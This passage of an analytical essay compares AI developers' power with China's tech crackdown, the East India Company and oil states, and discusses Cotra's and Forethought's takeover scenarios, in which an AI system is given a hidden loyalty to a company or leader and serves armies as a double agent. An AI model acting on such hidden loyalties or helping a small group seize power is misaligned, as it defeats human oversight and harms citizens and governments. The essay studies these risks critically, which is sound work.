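Chinese companies can sue government agencies and sometimes win, but they have almost no chance of getting a court to block a decision that party leaders support, because the Communist Party controls the courts. In 2017 China's most senior judge publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. Anthropic, by contrast, could refuse the Pentagon knowing that a judge might block the penalty, as one soon did. A Chinese company in that position has to expect the full penalty. This probably does more than the size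 of the fine to explain why Alibaba accepted its punishment overnight.

### What the campaign cost

Ant provides the clearest figure for lost market value. In July 2023 it offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at $78.5 billion, down from about $315 billion before the cancelled share sale. That drop of roughly $236 billion is nearly 50 times the three fines combined. However, Ant set the buyback price itself, and higher capital requirements would reduce a lender's value under any government.

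Estimates for the large listed companies are less certain. Chen and Liu (2023), in *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine*, mention only "billions in market value", while press estimates often exceed $1 trillion, measured from the peak of share prices. After that peak, American interest rates also rose, China imposed pandemic lockdowns, and the United States threatened to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges. Not all of a fall in market value is lost output. When Alibaba had to let its merchants sell elsewhere, its shareholders' loss was partly a gain for the merchants and rival platforms.

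The best evidence that official attitudes mattered comes from 16 March 2022. After a sharp fall in Chinese shares, Vice-Premier Liu He's financial committee promised that day to finish the campaign against internet companies soon and to support the markets. Hong Kong's main index of technology shares rose by about 22% the same day, before any company's business had changed. Some of the rise was relief about the statement's other promises, so not all of it can be attributed to the news about the campaign.

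Investment is harder to assess. According to figures from the data company IT Juzi, published by the Financial Times in 2024, Chinese founders started 51,302 companies in 2018 but only 1,202 in 2023. A fall of 98% is hard to believe and is at least partly an artefact, because such databases tend to miss young companies until they raise money. Foreign venture capital did become scarcer, partly because of American restrictions on investing in China.

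Alibaba's workforce fell by nearly 8%, from about 255,000 in March 2022 to 235,000 a year later, but its sales were also growing slowly, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the government's regulatory campaign. The cause is clearer in private tutoring, where the government banned for-profit lessons in school subjects in July 2021. The ban wiped out most of the industry, and New Oriental alone dismissed 60,000 people. Unemployment among young people in Chinese cities reached 21.3% in June 2023, but no reliable estimate separates the campaign's effect from those of the lockdowns and the property collapse.

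### Why Beijing softened

After Liu's statement, regulators began approving games again, and DiDi's apps returned in January 2023. That July, the authorities fined Ant and announced that most of the problems were solved and that they would move to "normalised supervision" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). On 17 February 2025, Xi Jinping met business leaders in Beijing, with Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in the audience. A law to promote the private economy took effect that May. It provides for equal access to markets and limits local officials' power to seize assets or pursue companies outside their own region, but it also requires private companies to uphold the party's leadership.

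One explanation is that the government's dependence on private companies eventually constrained it. Officials routinely say that these companies provide more than 80% of urban jobs. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada connects the government's friendlier tone in 2023 with a weak recovery, rising youth unemployment and tension with the United States. On this view, investors had the structural power that Lindblom and Block described, and it took about 16 months to affect policy.

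The other explanation is that officials had got what they wanted and would have gained little more by continuing. Ma had lost control of Ant, the central bank supervised its lending, and China had new laws on data and privacy.

Under the dependence explanation, the government eased its pressure on technology companies because the economic harm from continuing had grown, and under the alternative, because it had less left to gain. Either would account for the softening, so the softening alone can't show which is right. A government worried about economic harm would have reason to undo some of the campaign to win investors back, whereas a satisfied one would keep what it had gained. Officials did not give Ma back his control of Ant or let Alibaba restore its exclusive deals, which fits the alternative. But the timing of Liu's statement, at the bottom of a market crash, is hard to explain unless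 the economic harm had grown.

China's economic dependence on its technology companies seems to have affected how long the regulatory campaign against them lasted more than whether it succeeded. It also protected the companies only as a group. Officials feared for growth and employment across the private sector, but this did not stop them from cancelling Ant's share sale. A company that is singled out early may lose most of its value before investors' combined reaction forces the government to relent.

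### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

DeepSeek became valuable to the government in January 2025, when it released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Singh and Reuel report that hundreds of Chinese products and government services soon used its models, and that the state has used them for surveillance and explored military uses. DeepSeek also censors answers on subjects such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, as Chinese rules require. In return, it gets official praise and customers. It also faces closer control, and press reports in March 2025 said that some of its employees had to hand in their passports.

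The Chinese state, which had targeted Alibaba, came to treat it as a partner. A week after Xi's meeting, Alibaba announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, more than 20 times its 2021 fine. Less is public about how officials deal with Moonshot, an Alibaba-backed start-up that makes the Kimi models. Like every company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, Moonshot has to register its model with the internet regulator, which can withhold approval.

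The government has also tried to influence which chips these companies buy. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* describes an aggressive push to replace American software and circuitry. In July 2025 officials summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in its H20 chip. The press reported that autumn that officials had told Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying another Nvidia model and had barred foreign chips from state-funded data centres. The companies would probably have preferred Nvidia's chips, which are faster and work with the software they already use.

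The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried, with official encouragement, to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but had gone back to Nvidia after repeated failures. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had approved some purchases of Nvidia's better H200 chip. In Emerson's terms, the state had great power over DeepSeek but still depended on a foreign product that DeepSeek couldn't replace.

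### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Its founders started their company, Butterfly Effect, in China in 2022 and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore around the time an American venture capital firm invested. The state-run Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reports that the company also dismissed most of its Chinese staff and stopped serving users in China. Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus. Reuters put the price at about $2 billion.

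China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the Manus acquisition on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. According to a Financial Times report relayed by The Straits Times, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, summoned two of the founders to Beijing in March, questioned them about investment rules and told them they couldn't leave China. They faced no charges. On 27 April the commission banned the acquisition and ordered the companies to cancel it. The announcement, as carried in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no reasons.

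Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) explains why officials used a security review of foreign investment instead of export controls. China's list of controlled technologies doesn't specifically mention AI agents or language models, whereas a security review needs only a possible effect on national security and can reverse a completed deal. Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, thinks officials were also worried about Chinese data and about an apparent attempt to escape regulation by moving the company (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). Both conclude that officials cared where the technology was developed and gave little weight to where the company was now registered.

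Two accounts of the company's remaining ties to China conflict. Morgan Lewis describes the original Chinese company as dissolved, but The Straits Times reported that an affiliate, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, was still registered there. If the affiliate was still registered, the ban is weaker evidence about companies that have left China completely.

A Chinese agency was able to make Meta, an American company, return Manus, a business in Singapore. The founders were within the agency's reach, and Morgan Lewis lists a buyer's sales in China among the possible means of enforcement. Meta's apps are blocked in China, but Chinese companies advertise on them to foreign customers, and Meta reported $18.4 billion of revenue from China in 2024, about nine times the price of Manus. There is no public evidence that officials threatened this income, though the risk of losing it might have been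 enough without a threat.

China's order blocking Meta's acquisition of Manus at first looked largely symbolic. Meta had already built the technology into its products, and a person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that "it's hard to unwind a done deal", according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The same person saw the ban as a warning against similar deals and a bargaining chip before a summit between Xi and Trump. But by June Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). That month The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described a plan for earlier investors, including Tencent, to buy the company back for $2 billion. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*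 (2026) reported the buyback in August, and in September Manus announced that it was independent again under its founders.

If the price was the one planned, Meta recovered its money and lost some months of work. The ban may hurt China later, because it gives the next founders with the same ambition a reason to leave before they develop anything valuable. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, insists in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* that the ban doesn't stop AI companies from going abroad. At about the same time, though, the securities regulator tightened its treatment of Chinese businesses that list through offshore holding companies, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). Moving abroad may not satisfy Washington either. Morgan Lewis expects American officials to treat the ban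 as a sign that companies that have moved are still effectively Chinese.

### States with independent courts and open capital markets

ECAEF argues that Western governments reach much the same result as China when they invoke national security, using procurement and security designations instead of party control. The Manus order partly supports this, because a government without China's institutions can also force a buyer to give up a completed purchase. Zhou compares the order to the American system for screening foreign investment, which gives the president that power.

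The comparison is weaker for a domestic company that refuses a demand. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and kept its two exclusions, while no large Chinese technology company has tried anything similar since 2020. China also limits how much money its residents can take abroad, so they can't easily respond to a campaign like this one by selling everything and leaving. In a country without such limits, the cost $C$ would rise within days, as in Block's account of a reforming government.

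Weak courts also have a price for the state, because it can't easily promise to stop. Suppose a company earns a steady profit $\pi$ a year, investors want a return of $r$, and each year there is a probability $h$ that the state will take away everything the company is worth. Investors will then pay roughly

$$\frac{\pi}{r + h}.$$

With a profit of 10 and a required return of 8%, the company is worth 125 if $h$ is zero and 100 if $h$ is 2%. Every company that investors think could be next loses this fifth of its value, even if the state never acts against it. China passed its private-economy law partly to lower $h$, but investors know that the leaders who passed it can ignore it, and the Manus founders lost their freedom to travel ten months after it took effect. In a country with independent courts, investors can count on judges to limit some of the damage, but they will count on them less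 if the government often uses emergency powers against its own companies and judges usually allow it.

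## The East India Company and the prospect of a company stronger than a state

The East India Company had territory and soldiers, which China's internet companies lacked despite having hundreds of millions of customers. Founded in London in 1600 to trade with Asia, it controlled most of India by 1803 and employed an army of about 260,000 men, twice the size of Britain's own, according to the historian William Dalrymple (2015). People who fear that an AI company could become stronger than a state often cite the Company as a precedent. It overpowered states in India but never Britain, which lent it money, regulated it and finally took over its territory.

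### Taxes, dividends and votes in Parliament

In 1764 the Company's troops defeated the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, and his allies. In August 1765 he gave the Company the diwani, the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Robins (2012) reports in *The Corporation That Changed the World* that tax collection in Bengal rose from £606,000 in the year before the grant to a peak of £2.5 million two years later.

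The Company's shares stood at £165 when the news reached London in April 1766 and had risen to £223 by Christmas. In September, shareholders voted to raise the dividend from 6% to 10%, against the directors' wishes. They raised it again, to 12.5%, in May 1767, at a meeting that lasted from noon until four the next morning.

The government wanted a share too, partly to pay off its war debts. Ministers made the Company agree to pay the government £400,000 a year before it could pay the higher dividend, and Parliament capped the dividend at 10%. In return, the 1767 act recognised the Company's right to Bengal's taxes, according to *East India Company Acts of Parliament*, a list from the family-history society FIBIS.

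The £400,000 payment to the Treasury was about 16% of what the Company collected in Bengal at the peak, and roughly 4% of the British government's revenue of around £10 million. The 12.5% dividend the shareholders had voted themselves would have come to about the same amount on the Company's £3.2 million of stock.

The Company argued successfully that the diwani belonged to it and not to the Crown, even though the government had spent heavily defending the Company's possessions. Dalrymple points out that nearly a quarter of the MPs who upheld this claim held Company stock, which would have fallen sharply if the Crown had taken over. Former employees also came home rich and bought seats in Parliament. About 45 of them sat there between 1784 and 1790, but *The East India Company and Religion, 1698-1858* finds that they never acted as a single interest group, so their influence on laws about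 India was limited.

Parliament's inattention probably helped the Company as much as money did. The historian H. V. Bowen finds that before 1772 or 1773 few MPs thought they had any part in making policy for India, and that MPs preferred to leave India's problems to the Company.

### The loan of 1773 and its conditions

Drought struck Bengal in 1769 and led to famine in 1770. The Company kept collecting land tax and raised the rate, while some of its executives bought up grain and sold it at famine prices. Robins cites estimates of the death toll ranging from 1.2 million, by the historian Rajat Datta, to the 10 million that Warren Hastings, the Company's governor in Bengal, suggested in 1772. The Company spent 90,000 rupees on relief, about 0.5% of its annual revenue there.

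Dalrymple traces the Company's financial crisis to a shortfall in expected land revenue after the famine. But Hastings wrote in November 1772 that officials had violently kept collections at their former level. Both accounts may be true, because investors had expected Bengal to produce far more than it ever did.

On 15 July 1772 the East India Company's directors asked the Bank of England for £400,000, and two weeks later for another £300,000. The bank raised only £200,000. By August the directors were telling the government they would need a further £1 million. The company had debts of £1.5 million and owed £1 million in unpaid tax. A banking panic that had begun in London in June made it even harder to borrow elsewhere.

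Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773 and limited its dividend to 6% until it repaid the money. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*, the loan came in exchange for recognition that the British state had ultimate authority over the Indian territories. A second act that year put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of the territories, though the Company still ran them from day to day.

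In 1784, after a rival bill failed, William Pitt's government created a Board of Control. The government appointed its six members, who could monitor and direct the Company's policies, and got the final say on the Company's senior appointments in India. This system did not change fundamentally until 1858, according to *The East India Company “Interest” and the English Government, 1783-4* (1937).

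The Company kept growing under state control, and many of its conquests came after 1784. It was not reliably profitable for the state either. In 1793 it promised the public £500,000 a year, but according to Mr Creevey, a critic in a later parliamentary debate, it paid only once in 19 years and had to borrow £1.5 million from the public. IANS's *A Company in crisis* gives his figures, which he presumably chose to make the Company look bad.

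Parliament opened trade with India to competitors in 1813 and ended the Company's commercial business in 1833. After Indian soldiers in the Company's army rebelled in 1857, Parliament transferred its territory and army to the Crown. By then the Company did little more than administer its territory and pay dividends, so the state gave up very little by replacing it. Shareholders kept their shares until the Company was dissolved in 1874.

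### Why an army in India gave no power over London

The Company was protected by Britain's reliance on it. In 1767 ministers accepted an annual payment instead of trying to claim Bengal's revenue for the Crown, and in 1773 they rescued the Company even though it had made a famine in Bengal worse. But the Company's need for cash allowed the state to impose control. Parliament had not done so during the famine in 1770, and acted only once the directors had run out of lenders.

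In Emerson's terms, the Company and the British government depended heavily on each other, but the Company's dependence was more urgent in 1772. A government could manage for a year without £400,000, whereas a company that can't pay its bills may have only weeks. An AI developer could end up in the same position, which is one reason the 2025 argument over a federal backstop mattered. A rescue would let the government set conditions it could not get through Congress at other times.

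A company can have enormous power over a distant country but very little over its home state, which can arrest its directors. The East India Company's army was no use against ministers in Westminster. Parliament had to renew the charter that gave the Company its monopoly, its directors lived within reach of British courts, and it needed British ships and soldiers when it fought the French.

Bengal's rulers had no such hold over the Company. It had defeated them in battle, it collected their taxes, and its shareholders lived elsewhere. A country that relies on a foreign AI company, but has no authority over it and no substitute for its product, is closer to their position than to Parliament's. It has to hope that the company's home state will restrain the company. After the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, Britain took eight years to pass its first serious law on how the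 Company governed, and at least a million people in Bengal starved in that time.

### Cotra's argument

In a column for Bloomberg, Gautam Mukunda compares today's leading AI developers with the East India Company, noting that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sat with heads of government at a recent G7 summit. Their attendance is weak evidence of power, because the hosts can stop inviting them. Mukunda admits that no AI company has a quarter of a million soldiers, as the East India Company did, but says drones may make soldiers unnecessary.

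Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, makes a more exact argument that starts from the need to use AI against AI. If AI systems can find weaknesses in software faster than people can, developers need AI to find and repair them first. Auditors would need it to detect AI-run fraud, and police might need it against armed drones. Eventually every army would rely on AI for protection from other AI-run armies. A government with several good AI suppliers could tolerate this much dependence.

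Cotra accepts that the leading companies' AI systems are now similarly capable, but she worries that this could change once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Progress might then become so fast that a lead of a few months would mean a vast difference in ability. The company in the lead when AI matches human researchers could soon have a system that neither human institutions nor any rival's AI could defend against. The government would have to rely on that company's AI for protection from the same AI.

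The company could use this position in two ways. It could train the system to be loyal to the company or its chief executive and then sell it to the government, leaving the police and army dependent on something like double agents. Or it could keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra says all of this depends on how quickly progress accelerates. She treats the danger that AI systems might escape human control as a separate problem.

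### Coups with fewer accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined similar dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They start from the claim that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. A leader who could replace these people with AI systems would need far fewer accomplices.

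The report describes three ways AI could make this possible. A leader might openly deploy systems that obey only him. Someone involved in building a system might give it a hidden loyalty, which it would keep after an army or ministry adopted it. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or weapons design. Any of these could help officers stage a military coup, an elected leader dismantle the checks on his power, or a private group build its own force.

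The uprising of 1857 shows how much the old constraint could matter. The Company had survived parliamentary inquiries, near-bankruptcy and the loss of its trade, but its rule ended after its own soldiers turned on it. An army of machines trained to obey would not have rebelled. (The same refusal by soldiers and officials gives citizens some of their hold over their own government.)

Davidson and his co-authors see both heads of state and company executives as potential threats, so putting the state in charge of AI would not remove the danger. A reader of Cotra's essay, writing as Linch, replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the government. If nationalisation happened, presidents or ministers might control which models the public gets and what values developers train into them. The Pentagon's 2026 threat to make Anthropic supply Claude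 under the Defense Production Act gives Linch's view some support.

### How close the leading developers are

Outsiders can partly check whether one developer is pulling away from the rest. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the world's best model at some point in the past two or three years. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money and computers than any start-up.

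Goldstein and Salib also argue that developers of open models consistently catch up with the frontier in about six months. Estimates of the delay vary with the method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at 5 to 22 months in 2024, and at about three months on its own index in late 2025. Competition has also pushed prices down. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model in early 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August.

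Other scholars expected the market to become more concentrated. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If $C(Q)$ is the cost of supplying a quantity $Q$, the condition is

$$C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2).$$

Training a model is a large one-time cost, while answering each question costs little. Goldstein and Salib use rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it for all its users. On those figures, one company could serve everyone for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion because both have to train a model. This is strictly speaking a natural monopoly, but the second company adds only 17% to the total. Goldstein and Salib are right that such a cost isn't enough to keep competitors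 out. But the $1 billion leaves out failed experiments, researchers' pay and much of the cost of data centres, all of which make it more expensive to stay near the frontier.

Their claim that a model as good as the best is cheap to train six months later also needs qualifying. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. After $t$ months, a model that first cost $F$ therefore costs

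$$F \cdot 2^{-t/8}.$$

At that rate, matching a given capability still costs 59% of the original amount after six months, and the cost takes two years to fall to an eighth. The example given is DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 after a training run costing about $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. But GPT-4 was 21 months old by then, and the $5 million excludes DeepSeek's earlier research. The example shows that old capabilities become cheap, but a government facing the newest model would want to know more than that.

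A better reason followers stay close is that capability rises slowly with computing power. If performance grows as the tenth root of computing power, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power still gets $10^{-0.1}$, or about 79%, of its performance. That may be good enough for writing letters, but it may not be in a contest between an attacker and a defender if the weaker system misses the one flaw that the stronger system finds.

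Some scholars also expected a popular company to stay ahead because its users' conversations would help it train better models. Goldstein and Salib think such data matters much less now. Developers improve models mainly by having them attempt hard problems with checkable answers, so they need well-designed problems more than they need millions of users.

Goldstein and Salib discuss the market for models but leave aside the more concentrated markets further up the supply chain. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes some of those markets as monopolies or oligopolies.

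A competitive market also does not mean that AI companies will be politically weak. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045 in which four AI companies are immensely powerful, even though each makes a profit of only 1% on revenue of $10 trillion. A government in that world could still replace any one of the four with another, as the Pentagon did with Claude, but it would have more trouble if all four wanted the same thing.

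### When a lead of a few months would matter

The evidence on competition comes mostly from years when people did most of the research and companies sold their best models fairly soon after training them. Trailing companies learned from published papers, from employees who changed jobs and from the models themselves. The leading company Cotra describes might prevent this by having AI do the research and keeping the results inside the company.

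Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every $d$ months and that a rival follows the same path $\tau$ months behind. The leader's capability then exceeds the rival's by a factor of

$$2^{\tau/d}.$$

The doubling times in the table are invented.

| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
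| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 weeks | 64 times | about 4,100 times |

Cotra's arithmetic is sound: a small gap in time can mean a large gap in ability. But the rival still reaches the leader's present level three or six months later, however fast both are moving. A 64-fold advantage that lasts three months is dangerous only if the leader can use that time to do something irreversible or slow the rival down. The East India Company took 47 years to get from its first big conquests in Bengal to Delhi. A company with vastly better AI might work much faster, but it would have to fit decades of organising and building into a few months.

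Research may also accelerate less than the number of AI researchers suggests, because experiments need chips. Let $L$ be the amount of research labour, human and artificial, $K$ the computing power for experiments, and $a$ a number between 0 and 1 for how much labour matters. A simple assumption is that the speed of progress is proportional to

$$L^{a}K^{1-a}.$$

If a company multiplies its research labour by 1,000 while its supply of chips stays the same, progress becomes about 32 times faster when $a$ is 0.5 but only four times faster when $a$ is 0.2. At four times the present speed, a three-month lead would equal a one-year lead today. That would be a large commercial advantage, and perhaps a serious military one, but it is far from the last row of the table. Nobody knows the value of $a$, and it may change if AI systems learn to get more from each experiment.

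### Chips, power, courts and guards

An AI company today needs the state more than the East India Company needed Parliament. It buys chips from foreign factories, usually through a single designer, and draws electricity from publicly regulated grids. It relies on courts to enforce its contracts with cloud companies and investors, and on the police to protect its staff and data centres. In June 2026 Anthropic responded to a letter from the Commerce Department by switching off its two newest models within hours. Anthropic's only means of resisting this kind of authority has ever been the courts, which are part of the same state.

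These needs make Cotra's second scenario, in which a company develops its own weapons, harder to believe. A weapon design is useless without factories, materials and tests, which are difficult to hide from the state whose army the weapon would threaten. The company would also have to keep its data centres running while the government tried to cut off their electricity. Robots that could build factories without human help would weaken this objection, but someone would have to develop them first.

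Her scenario of a disloyal system inside the armed forces avoids the problem, because the government supplies the weapons, the electricity and the guards. It also explains why the state might fail to use its authority in time. Officials who don't know about the system's hidden loyalty have no reason to act. If they find out after the army already depends on the system, switching it off would leave the country undefended. The Pentagon needed about seven months to confirm that it had removed Claude, even though it had good replacements. Without them, it could have removed Claude only by accepting a weaker defence.

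Cotra considers keeping several companies level with one another, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each less time for safety. She is more interested in two other rules, one of which would make companies sell any model they use internally. This would stop a company from keeping the best AI to itself, but it would also put dangerous abilities on the market. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations for that reason. Giving the government and a few independent bodies access would avoid part of this conflict.

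The other rule would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise. This would directly address the hidden-loyalty problem. But people disagree about what the law requires, as the two courts in Anthropic's case did, and somebody would have to decide which interpretation to train into the model. If the president decided, the rule would produce the situation Linch fears. Both of Cotra's rules would also need an outside inspector, because a company could falsely claim to follow them.

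### Evidence that a lead had become decisive

Cotra's argument depends mainly on the premise that automated research would give a single company a lead that was too large to defend against and lasted long enough to exploit. Governments could depend wholly on AI for their defence without any company overpowering them, provided that they had several suppliers of similar quality. A company that automated its research could also gain no lasting advantage if its rivals did the same a few months later. The record of competition so far is only weak evidence against the premise, because it predates the kind of research she describes.

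The length of the lead in months would be the most direct evidence of whether the leading company is pulling away. If rivals took six months to match one leading model, nine to match the next and fifteen to match the one after, the lead would be growing in a way that a table of doubling times can't show. A growing gap in test scores would be less alarming if the delay stayed constant.

It would also help to know how much faster research has become, measured by how long a company takes to reach a preset level of performance with a fixed amount of computing power. If that time kept shrinking as AI took over more of the research, chips would be a weaker constraint than sceptics expect. The share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor measure, because engineers may produce ten times as much code and still wait weeks for chips.

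Governments could test the defence premise themselves by giving a security team the best model from a few months earlier, or the best open model, and having another team attack its network with the newest one. If the defenders usually held out, a lead of a few months would not force anyone to rely on the leading company. If they began to lose nearly every time, it would, at least for cyber defence.

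All these tests require access to models that companies haven't released. Public rankings compare only the systems on sale, so they could still show a close race after the leading company had stopped selling its best system.

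## Oil states and the prospect of governments that no longer need workers

Citizens could lose much of their influence over their government if AI did most of the work the government now needs from people. This could happen even if the government had several good AI suppliers, none of them strong enough to threaten it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) both warn that large enough job losses would weaken people as citizens as well as workers. No country has ever replaced most of its workforce, so the closest thing to a test comes from states that depend on oil revenue.

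### The argument

The two works overlap enough to set out as one argument:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they need their taxes, their work and their military service.
2. AI could come to supply most of this more cheaply than people do.
3. Competition with other states, and the wish for more control at home, would push governments to use it.
4. A government that needed its citizens less would lose less by ignoring them.
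5. Governments would therefore respond to citizens less, even if elections continued.

In Emerson's terms, the argument is about how much of the state's dependence on its people AI could remove.

The evidence that states respond to people they need is mostly historical. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their populations for money and soldiers. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, dictatorships that invested in education and became democracies about two generations later. Drago and Laine give the much older example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power then spread more widely. These cases make the claim plausible, but being needed doesn't guarantee people influence.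 The Soviet Union relied on enormous numbers of workers and soldiers and gave them very little say.

The claim about AI is a prediction. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, through many waves of automation, because people moved from the tasks machines took over to other tasks. The prediction holds only if AI also takes over the tasks people would move to. Payroll data so far show much less than that. Firms are hiring fewer beginners in some occupations, but total employment is growing.

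If such AI arrived, governments would have reasons to adopt it. A state that insisted on human soldiers and planners might fall behind states that used AI. AI officials under someone's control also wouldn't take bribes, build their own followings or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

The two works disagree about who would end up with power. Drago and Laine expect the people who control AI to hold it, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think everyone could lose control, as people's loss of influence over the economy, culture or the state weakened their influence over the other two, and that this could end in human extinction. The claim about governments and citizens doesn't depend on this more extreme conclusion, which needs further assumptions.

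### How oil money can replace citizens

The economist Hazem Beblawi gave the standard definition of a rentier state in 1987. In such a state, foreigners pay the rent, it goes directly to the government, and only a few people help produce it. Oil fits this definition well because a few thousand engineers can produce most of a country's income, and the government can collect it without asking anyone else for money.

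*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) sorts the explanations of how oil revenue might protect a government from its people. One is low taxation, since people who pay little tax may demand less say in how the government spends. The government can also spend oil money on patronage, buying off discontent with jobs and subsidies, or on a larger police force and army. A different kind of explanation is that growth based on oil doesn't bring the social and cultural changes, such as a better-educated population, that usually support democracy.

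Case studies support some of this. After the discovery of oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchants who had previously financed them. When foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad declined in Jordan in the 1980s, pressure for political representation grew. Ross also cites John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they spent tax money. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, but the revolts didn't turn into demands for democracy.

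A government that doesn't need its people may still treat them well. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states. Oman's ruler had reason to fear his people, so he provided hospitals and schools, but Omanis still had no power to replace him.

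Saudi Arabia is a more recent example of the connection between work and rights. The government has wanted more women in paid jobs as it tries to reduce its reliance on oil, and it let women drive from 2018. Drago and Laine attribute the change to this incentive. The example only partly supports their theory, because just weeks before the change took effect, the government arrested several of the women who had campaigned for it. The need for workers seems to have made the government much more willing to grant economic freedoms than political ones.

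### The statistical dispute over oil and democracy

Ross ran the first careful statistical test of whether reliance on oil is associated with less democracy. He used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and measured reliance as fuel exports divided by GDP. The figure was 46% for Kuwait, 34% for Saudi Arabia, 19% for Venezuela and 13% for Norway. Ten of the fifteen most reliant states were in the Middle East, so he adjusted for income, the Muslim share of the population and other differences to separate the effect of oil from that of the region.

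Oil exports were still strongly associated with authoritarian rule, inside and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar association, but farm exports did not. Rentier-state theory predicts this difference, because farming employs many more people for the same value of exports and the money mostly goes to private sellers. Ross found at least limited support for each of his explanations. The article became influential, with almost 4,000 citations according to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

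In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that this kind of comparison can mistake old differences between countries for an effect of oil. Suppose one country scores 2 out of 10 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, and another scores 9 throughout and never finds any. Comparing them would associate oil with 7 points less democracy, although the discovery changed nothing. Haber and Menaldo collected much longer historical data and tested whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no such effect, and in many of their calculations, greater reliance on resources was associated with slightly more democracy.

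Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long series obscure a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, much as Vernon's obsolescing bargain predicts, and the money began to reach rulers directly. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to differ between the two periods, they found that oil harmed democracy in the later period. If oil reduced a country's democracy score by 2 points in the last 30 years of a 130-year series and had no effect earlier, the average effect over the whole series would be less than half a point, which is easy to miss.

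This reply is persuasive because, under the theory, oil can free a government from its taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But the dispute continues. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several measures of democracy and several methods, and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person. The region also matters. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning showed that Latin America's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Dunning thinks that oil money can make democracy less frightening to the rich, because an elected government can pay for schools and pensions without taking their property. That would reassure the rich less in an AI economy, where the owners of AI might have the most to lose from taxes.

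Together, the studies suggest that oil has probably helped some autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, but the evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker.

### Why Norway stayed democratic

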